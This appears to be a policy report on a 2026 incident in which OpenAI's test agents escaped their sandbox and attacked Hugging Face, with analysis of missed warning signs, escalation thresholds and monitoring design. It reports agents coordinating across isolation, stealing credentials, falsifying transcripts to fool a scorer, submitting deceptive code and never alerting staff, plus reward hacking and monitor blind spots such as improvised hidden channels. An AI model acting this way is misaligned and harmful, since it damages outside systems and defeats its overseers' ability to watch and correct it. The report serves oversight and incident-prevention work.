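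The staff failed to recognize what they were seeing and made the wrong decision about it. They had evidence that agents meant to be isolated were cooperating and moving beyond their limits, but they treated it as an oddity in one test. Stopping the test would have done little harm, since OpenAI could have repeated it later. Continuing was risky because the staff didn't know how far the agents had already got.

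OpenAI has since made pausing the default when its reasoning monitors raise one of the most severe alerts. The staff who are paged should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had established that their alert was genuine. If this rule had existed and covered alerts from the network tool, they would have had to stop the test 14 days before the break-in.

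### 5 July: the wrong problem fixed

The agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found accounts and software that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and concluded that someone had compromised the service at administrator level. This time they acted fast, taking the service offline that same day, revoking the agents' credentials and closing the route the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the service's developer, and on 7 July the hacking tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Rebuilding the service had wiped the message board, but the agents set up a new one that day.

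Every step in the chain worked on 5 July except recognition. The responders treated the event as a software flaw and fixed it, but the models and their tasks stayed the same. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget will keep looking for another way out, so fixing one flaw could work only if there were no others.

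The responders might have seen this if they had known about the earlier sightings. Someone who sees only a network scan or a compromised service can dismiss it as an oddity or a bug, but together the sightings showed a pattern of agents cooperating and escaping since May. The people who made them had no shared record for comparing them, or at least none that the leaders used.

The model that drove the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet. When OpenAI later searched the records of one of its training runs, it found that agents had probed their infrastructure more and more as the run went on, and that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Some of this misconduct earned the model rewards, which would have reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what the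 model did in July, and nobody knows how it would have behaved if the company had halted training in May. But the model got more practice each week that OpenAI didn't respond, so ignoring a warning sign during training is worse than ignoring one from a finished model.

### July: a monitor that was not running

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had cut the agents off and published a notice before OpenAI detected anything. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

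The alert that finally led staff to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual account activity on OpenAI's own network. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nobody connected any of this with Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, although California's AI law did not require the company to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

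The one clear failure of detection lasted from 8 to 18 July. Reasoning monitors, which are AI systems that read another model's written reasoning and actions and flag anything suspicious, might have prevented it. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says if its current monitoring system had been running, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face.

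The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI tested its monitors after the incident, and had already used what it learned to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour, which made this attack easier to catch than a new one would be. Someone also has to act on a page. OpenAI had two weeks' notice from the alert of 27 June and more than six from the team in May, and neither warning led it to stop. A day's notice would have been enough only if the people who received it had been readier to act.

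OpenAI also left out protections that it gives its customers' agents. In experiments after the incident, adding the standard instructions and software from its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These protections might have prevented the attack even if nobody had noticed a sign, but with them the test would no longer measure how dangerous the models can be.

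### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents behaved: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They relied mainly on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

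They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they hoped files at Hugging Face would show them how to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they had broken into Hugging Face unnecessarily.

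Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they note that more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the share was closer to 50% under looser criteria. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said their aim was to fool the automated scorer.

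The agents tried to falsify records that OpenAI's staff might have read, but their target was the scorer. This distinction is easily lost in retelling: Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who want a deeper investigation, wrote that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's staff.

Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A few agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Some argued against particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Each objection was a warning that OpenAI could have seen at the time if a monitor had been watching, but an institution can't rely on agents to report one another.

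### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also excluded questions about its safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

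The investigators needed that access because the transcripts were far too long to read in six days. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have been too harsh. They did not notice the model lying about its findings, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

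Some LessWrong readers criticised these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One wrote that "this cannot be called an independent report in any sense", arguing that OpenAI could remove what it disliked and refuse to invite the investigators next time. The commenter praised the researchers' work but wanted a neutral body with access and editorial freedom like those the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another reader complained that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. A third agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first set of data proved inadequate.

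METR concedes part of the criticism, acknowledging in its report that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes otherwise.

The findings do not look like a whitewash, since a company protecting its reputation would probably not have published that 700 of its agents had joined an attack. The restrictions on scope are a more serious problem, because they excluded the questions this case is most useful for answering: what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and why they did not act. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but as a paid adviser to OpenAI.

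The account of the missed signs therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself. What it admits is probably true, since it had no obvious reason to invent its own failure. But it may have left out other signs, or better reasons to act on the ones it describes. Its two publications also differ slightly. The technical report says only that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day admits a mistake by saying that they "should have".

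### Detection and response

Better detection would have closed the gap in July, but it would have helped much less with the three earlier signs, which people had already detected. OpenAI carried out decisions quickly once it made them. It took the shared service offline on the day it found the compromise, and on 19 July it began stopping the tests in under six hours. Even at half that speed, if it had acted on 26 May or 27 June, it would have begun stopping the tests weeks earlier. Almost all the delay came before anyone with authority treated the signs as a reason to stop.

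Some of the changes OpenAI has announced are sensible remedies for the failures of May and June. It plans to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. It is also building tools to halt tests of a given type across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, though. OpenAI did stop its hacking tests in early July, fixed the problems it had found and restarted the tests, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. If it had made the same repairs in June, the attack might have just come on a different date. A pause is useful if people use it to find out why the agents misbehaved and don't restart until they know.

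The case is famous because it ended badly, so it also can't show how reliable such signs are. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the on-call staff made an unusual blunder or an ordinary judgement that is nearly always right, or how often a rule to pause whenever in doubt would halt work unnecessarily. It is also unclear how typical OpenAI is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, but companies can only disclose the cases they find.

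The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of the company. This was lucky for OpenAI, because the models were still running on its computers and it could shut them down even though it responded eight days late. If the agents had copied themselves to machines elsewhere during those eight days, OpenAI could not have shut them down by stopping the tests.

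## Choosing the danger signs and how much evidence should trigger action

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide on the spot whether to stop a test because agents were moving around a research network. OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which suggests the on-call staff had no clear rule to follow. An organisation can make much of this judgement in advance by writing down which observations count as danger signs and how sure it has to be before it acts.

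### From a worry to a list of signs

To turn a worry such as "our agents might slip out of our control" into signs that can be found in a log, a team can start from the harm and work backwards. To escape control, an agent would probably have to reach a machine outside its test environment, get hold of a password and keep people from noticing. Each step leaves a trace in some record, though that record may go unread. "Gets hold of a password" becomes "a test machine logs in with a credential that nobody issued to the test", which a security team can look for. A good check on the wording, which "suspicious behaviour" would fail, is whether two engineers given the same log agree that the sign is there.

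*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies indications and warning, a method US analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts first define the threat, here a state in which an AI system has left its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, limit or undo the results. They then list *indicators*, behaviours that would suggest movement towards that state, and collect *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. For example, "An agent acquires access it was not given" is an indicator, and the use of strangers' Hugging Face tokens by OpenAI's agents on 26 May is an indication. Together, the indications determine a warning level, which should prompt responses prepared in advance.

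The framework has seven indicators. The right-hand column gives some of the traces that someone using it would watch for.

| Indicator | Behaviour | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the target is |
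| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains outside access or resources | Unexpected network connections; unusual permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal nobody intended | Good results in training, harmful methods or poor results elsewhere |
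| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned after release | Unlogged changes to the model; declining truthfulness |

Some danger signs are much easier to use than others. Testers can check a log for a network connection, but a decline in truthfulness is hard to judge unless somebody measured truthfulness earlier. Goal misgeneralisation may become visible only when a system enters a new setting, which could be too late, but testers can sometimes trigger it deliberately. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained a game-playing agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

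The warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indications, to 5, where control has failed and harm is occurring at scale. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across deployments, or two indicators together. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

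These criteria can conflict. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) put the summer's incidents at Level 2 because they had reached real systems and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. But it matched one of them, the attempt to slip malicious code into a public project during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, to three indicators, which is a feature of Level 4. Level 2 is defensible if the levels describe the whole field, since such incidents were not yet widespread, but it is less defensible as a rating of that one event. A company that has to respond to single events needs a scale that rates each one regardless of how common such events are.

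### Watching what the agent is allowed to do

Apollo Research's playbook divides loss of control into three degrees (deviation, bounded and strict) according to severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues drew these distinctions by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. An event counts as a deviation if it stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. A user of the scheme would therefore watch how far the damage extends and whether attempts to contain it are working, rather than wait for strict loss of control, which comes too late to serve as a warning sign.

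For earlier signs, the playbook uses the circumstances in which an AI system operates, because Stix and colleagues think a model's abilities and tendencies are still too poorly understood to rely on. These circumstances are the deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (what the environment lets it do) and its permissions (what it may do without asking). Suppose a developer uses an agent to fix bugs. Moving it onto the code that trains new models changes the context to one that Stix and colleagues consider high-stakes. Giving it internet access adds an affordance, and letting it merge its own code without approval adds a permission. Someone following the playbook would reassess the risk after each change.

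These signs are useful because they don't depend on the model's honesty. The company can look up what access it granted, even if the silent-onset view is right. But wide permissions show how bad a failure could be, not that one is coming. A busy developer may also widen permissions every week and can't treat each change as an emergency. Combinations of signs are more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions in all the summer incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time and there was some route to the internet. A company could refuse to start any test that meets all three conditions, without waiting for an agent to misbehave.

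### What makes a good sign

A good danger sign appears before the harm, can be observed by someone who will report it, is hard to explain away, and is hard for the AI system to suppress. Few signs do well on all four criteria.

| Sign | Before the harm? | Can a likely reporter see it? | Hard to explain away? | Hard to suppress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned network access | Usually | Yes, the security team | Only with a written list of permitted destinations | Fairly, if the logs are out of the agent's reach |
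| Concealment from overseers | Sometimes | Only when it fails | Often | No |
| Tampering with logs | Usually | Yes, if a second copy exists | Yes | Only with a protected copy |
| Coordination between agents | Often | Only if someone reads the channel | Only if the agents were meant to be isolated | No, they can move to another channel |

Unsanctioned network access is probably the best general-purpose trigger. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before the break-in, although after the tests restarted the gap was only three days. The usual excuse is a misconfiguration, as in Anthropic's test runs. One Claude model recognised that its plan would be an attack on the real internet, then decided that the environment must be staged and went ahead. A list of permitted destinations, enforced and logged outside the test machine, would have revealed the breach without anyone having to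 determine what the model believed. Where testers deliberately allow internet access, as the UK institute did, the trigger has to be contact with a target that isn't on the list.

Concealment is the most alarming of the four danger signs and the least dependable, because people see only the attempts that fail. A company can automatically check for one form of it, tampering with logs, by sending a second copy of each record to a place where agents cannot write and comparing the two. A changed line is stronger evidence of tampering than a missing line, which may be a technical fault. In July, this comparison could have exposed many of the records that OpenAI's agents falsified.

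Coordination appeared earliest at OpenAI, 60 days before the break-in, when an agent left a note asking others for help. But developers often want agents to work together, so the sign needs a precise definition, such as "two agents configured to be separate exchange a message". Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody monitors. The Institute for Security and Technology describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised one from public text-sharing and file-drop sites. Monitoring one message board would have missed this traffic, so coordination is a more useful sign when tracked together with network access.

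### How sure is sure enough

After spotting a sign, a decision-maker rarely knows whether the danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and r the share of the loss that acting prevents. Without action, the expected loss is p × L. With action, the organisation pays C whether or not the danger is real, and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is better when

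C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

Subtracting the second term from both sides leaves C < p × r × L, so the rule is to act when

p > C/(L × r)

Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a possible $100 billion loss. The decision-maker should pause if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2% (1/(100 × 0.5)), so even an alarm that is 97% likely to be false justifies a pause. If the danger seemed only 0.2% likely beforehand, a sign about ten times as common when the danger is real as when it isn't would raise the probability to about 2%.

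The result depends heavily on L and r, which are also the hardest numbers to estimate. The table keeps the cost of the pause at $1 billion.

| Possible loss | Pause prevents 10% | Pause prevents 50% | Pause prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 20% | 11% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |

Halving either the loss or the share prevented doubles the threshold. In the top left corner, the pause would prevent at most as much loss as it causes, so it is never worth it. If staff do not use a pause to find the cause, r may be close to zero, and then the pause is not justified however alarming the evidence is.

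When the loss is uncertain, the threshold depends mostly on the largest possible losses. If $10 billion and $1 trillion are equally likely, the average loss is $505 billion and the threshold at r = 0.5 is about 0.4%. Averaging the two thresholds would give about 10%, which is far too high. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They don't derive the number, but it looks higher than this arithmetic requires, because the worst case would cost far more than $100 billion.

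The formula assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, but a decision-maker could often wait a day and learn more. Waiting is sensible if the lead time allows it, though there is often a cheaper action to take in the meantime. Stopping a single test might cost $1 million and prevent only 10% of a $100 billion loss, which would be worthwhile if the probability of that loss were above 0.01%. On 27 June, OpenAI could have stopped one test while far from sure that a catastrophe was coming.

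### Why decision-makers wait for near-certainty

A company deciding whether to pause may face a different calculation, because it pays for the pause while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. If the company would bear only $2.1 billion of the $100 billion loss, its private threshold for pausing is 1/(2.1 × 0.5), or 95%, so it would demand near-certainty even if it judged the odds correctly.

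Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the same problem in general terms: each company does too little to prepare for failure because it bears the costs while the benefits are spread widely. He adds that firms resist written triggers because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less towards avoiding a catastrophe when they did not know where its threshold lay. If rivals carry on with the same dangerous work, one company's pause may prevent 5% of the loss instead of 50%, which raises the threshold for action in the main example from 2% to 20%.

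A pause that prevents a disaster is also hard to defend afterwards, because people can see the $1 billion it cost but not the disaster it prevented. An executive who expects to be blamed for false alarms will wait for proof, so an organisation that wants people to act on a 2% chance of disaster has to accept in advance that most of their pauses will be unnecessary.

### How near misses become reassuring

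People also misjudge p, particularly after a close call. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations treat near misses as successes and then feel safer. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to a successful mission, and clearly lower when they led to a failure.

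In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments, students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover. They had estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged, and their reward depended on their decisions. All of them saw data on past failures, but Dillon and Tinsley left out a final paragraph about near misses for one group. The students who read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that the risk people feel can fall while the risk they would calculate stays the same.

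If the odds of failure are unknown, it is rational to be somewhat reassured by an uneventful run. Suppose an engineer thinks a practice is equally likely to fail 5% or 30% of the time, an average of 17.5%. After one uneventful run, the estimate should fall to about 15.6%. This is a small change, and a run that avoided failure only by luck should reassure the engineer less than one in which nothing went wrong.

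*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. The pattern appeared in scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and oil drilling, but it may not hold everywhere. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), an experiment, found that near-losses changed what people bought and sold when they had to guess how others would behave, but did not change individual valuations.

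AI developers face the same choice of interpretation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in their test environment and given up. This could mean that the environment was secure, or that the models stayed inside only because they lacked persistence. The second interpretation would have been a better guide to what a more persistent model did in July. Dillon-Merrill (2020) suggests that because people judge the same facts differently, any account of them has to make the vulnerability clear. An incident form could do this by requiring staff to record whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

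The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower version of this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, noted that there was a backup, and accepted the risk. They found and explained more damage after later flights, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that the last decision had been right. Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way a departure from the design gradually became what everybody expected.

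The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest previous launch, after which they had found serious damage. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers withdrew the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. In Vaughan's explanation, people accepted the risk one small step at a time by following the procedures for doing so, and no one had to break the rules.

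A written trigger helps only if it keeps the original expectation in place. If the rule is that isolated agents must never exchange messages, the tenth harmless message breaches it as much as the first. Staff may have good reasons to change the rule, but someone outside the project should approve the change, and should never do so while that danger sign is under investigation.

### When alarms are usually false

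A rule that triggers at 2% will produce many false alarms, and people may stop listening, though evidence from natural hazards is mixed on whether they do. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signs let harm build up.

In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. According to PreventionWeb, researchers found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, and the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave. False alarms do appear to matter for tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise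 in the rate increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. They also found that forecasters could not save lives just by issuing fewer warnings, because the additional deaths from missed tornadoes would roughly offset the lives saved by greater trust.

One reason for the difference may be that people could see Bertha was real and it hit the neighbouring state, so the warning did not look foolish. A false alarm about an AI agent may leave no evidence that the worry was reasonable. Developers can reduce the damage by explaining what staff saw and why it met the rule, and by keeping the response to weak signs mild enough that people can tolerate many false alarms.

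### A scale that works before there is harm

Severity levels fixed in advance can do this, as long as they don't depend on harm. Many companies rank incidents by impact, but Surfing Complexity's *You’re missing your near misses* (2025) points out that every near miss then has zero severity. The agent notes and unsanctioned connections of May would also have scored zero. The example below instead rates what an agent did and how much control the company still has. It applies to tests and internal use, and an event gets the highest level whose description it meets.

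| Level | What staff observe | Who decides | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to cross a limit and a safeguard blocks it | On-call engineer | Record it and search for similar cases within one working day; the test may continue |
| 2 | One agent crosses a limit, with no sign of concealment or contact with outsiders' systems | Incident lead | Stop that test within 30 minutes; restart only once the cause is known |
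| 3 | Isolated agents cooperate to cross a limit, an agent tampers with records or gains administrator access, or a Level 2 event recurs after a fix | Head of security | Stop all tests of that model within an hour and cancel its credentials |
| 4 | An agent enters an outsider's system without permission, or staff cannot confirm that they can stop it | Chief executive | Stop every agent running that model at once; warn those affected and the authorities |

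Each role needs a named person and a named deputy, and staff must be able to reach one of them at any hour. If neither answers in time, the default action goes ahead. Anyone may raise the level, but only the decision-maker for the current level may lower it, and they must give written reasons. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since staff can stop a test without first showing that it is dangerous.

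Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, show why the third column matters. They combined AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws into a description of a typical company, and found that it named nobody as responsible for pausing or restricting AI systems, or for reporting incidents. It named someone with authority to widen a deployment, but nobody with authority to narrow it. Companies may have such people without saying so publicly. If they don't, staff could assess an alarm correctly and still all wait for someone else to act.

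On this scale, the behavior seen at OpenAI in May would have reached Level 3, because agents meant to be separate were sharing a message board and going online without permission. The head of security would have had to stop the model's tests more than six weeks before the break-in. But it is easy to design a scale that catches a known case, and the same rule would also stop safe tests.

The cost may still be acceptable. Suppose Level 2 leads to 100 unnecessary stops a year at $50,000 each, or $5 million. If Level 2 would prevent 10% of a $100 billion loss, it is worth the money when the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.05%. Level 4 would cost far more each time, so a company can afford far fewer mistakes there, and its description should be harder to meet by accident.

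## Monitoring AI systems so that danger signs are seen in time

A company can require staff to stop a test within 30 minutes of an agent crossing a limit, but they can't act until somebody notices. In 2026, noticing often took weeks. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company discovered it on 28 September. Monitoring means checking what agents do soon enough to act on it. It can fail because nobody collects the right records, nobody reads them, or the records are misleading.

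### What each kind of monitoring can show

A developer can monitor an agent in five places. The agent's written reasoning may explain why it is about to do something. Its tool calls, the requests it makes to run commands or open web pages, show what it tries to do. The developer can also monitor the machine the agent runs on (the host), the network that connects the host to everything else, and the system the agent acts on, such as a website that receives a form.

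| Where | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The agent's stated aim, sometimes before it acts | Reasons the agent does not write down |
| Tool calls | Commands, pages opened, forms sent | Whether a normal-looking action was permitted |
| Host machine | New accounts, programs and changed files | Effects on other machines |
| Network | Destinations and amounts of data | Misuse of a permitted service |
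| System acted on | What the action changed | Which agent was responsible |

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live US State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

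The host machine probably showed nothing odd, since the model was using a browser as intended. The network records would have shown a connection to a government website, which is suspicious only to someone who knows the test wasn't supposed to go there. The State Department received some unfinished forms, but people also send those. The tool calls were the best place to catch this, with a rule that the test may send forms only to the practice site. That rule would have flagged the first application without anyone needing to know what the model was thinking.

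Records from the system an agent acts on are useful because the agent does not write them. A Mitiga co-founder complains in TechRadar that the new federal guidance lists the other four places but leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. He works for a security company, so he has an interest in more monitoring, but the Hugging Face case supports him. OpenAI had given many research agents the same credential for its software service, so the service's records could show that some agent had left a message, but the credential did not reveal which one. If each agent has its own credential, investigators can trace its actions and cancel its access without disturbing the others.

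### Tests and training runs

The incidents of 2026 came mostly from testing, training and internal use. Protections there were often weaker than in public products, which developers have reason to monitor because customers may misuse them. The models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the automatic review system that OpenAI uses in its products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions dating back to April by models that ran without the company's usual filters and monitoring. Anthropic found them in a review it began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

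Testers who want to measure a model's full ability have a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking requests, but not to remove an alarm, because an alarm does not stop the model from attacking the practice targets. If the alarm ends a run because the agent has reached a real company's server, the testers lose some data, but the test had already gone wrong.

Monitoring matters during training too, because rewards can reinforce misconduct that nobody stops, as may have happened at OpenAI. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found reward hacking, broken tasks or bad settings in more than 10% of the task sets it was using.

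Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and avoid safety monitoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to a comparable degree. Because the experiment exaggerates the fault, it doesn't show how much harm ordinary training does. Still, it suggests that a company that fails to monitor training may find the model harder to monitor later.

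Using outside evaluators creates another gap, because the developer and the evaluator may each assume that the other is watching. The office of US Representative Greg Casar asked in a letter whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic from the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic had not addressed the first question when the office asked it earlier. Anthropic has since told outside evaluators to check that a test environment is sealed before they begin, and to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test.

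### Why most alerts are false

Serious misconduct is rare, which makes it hard to find even with a good monitor. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of these will find nine. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions, it will raise about 1,000 false alerts. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% are real.

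If each alert takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take the company about 505 hours a day, which would require about 88 people working 40-hour weeks. They would see 111 false alerts for every real one and would probably start to skim.

A second stage of review can make this manageable. For example, a slower and more capable AI model could read the whole session behind each alert before a person sees the alert. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. The table compares this second stage with two ways of improving the first monitor.

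| Design | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 505 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 55 |
| Original monitor plus second stage | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 29 |

With the second stage, people see about 58 alerts a day. Five full-time reviewers could keep up with that volume over a week, but agents also run at night. Alerts would arrive at an average of 2.4 an hour, slightly faster than one person can read them. The company therefore needs two people on duty at all times, which takes about nine full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

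However, the company now misses about two bad sessions a day instead of one. It may miss more if the second model accepts the excuses an agent gives in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol did something like this when it helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A second stage that reads only actions and network records would be less prone to this problem.

The real rate of misconduct varies greatly with the work agents do. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 cyber tests it first reviewed, or about 43 per million. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, or two per million. Both Mythos Preview figures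 leave out anything the monitors missed.

Because of these differences, monitoring dangerous tests closely takes little work. The first imaginary monitor, applied to all 141,006 cyber tests, would raise about 146 alerts, of which roughly five would be real. One person could read all of them in two weeks. A company that can't review every session in its products can still review every alert from tests it runs with the safeguards switched off.

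A monitoring system can also act on an alert before a person reads it. A task stopped by mistake can be run again, so suppose that ending a harmless session wastes $10, while ending a bad one prevents an average loss of $100,000. By the rule from the previous section, ending the session is worthwhile if the chance that it is bad exceeds 10/100,000, or 0.01%. An alert with a 0.9% chance of being real is well above that threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a system for the company's tests. When the system detects an attempted escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

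### How long it took to notice in 2026

Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 were found by searching old records, long after the agents had acted. Three of them involved government systems and have fairly precise dates.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer found it | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, 9 days later |
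| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, after 54 days at most | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
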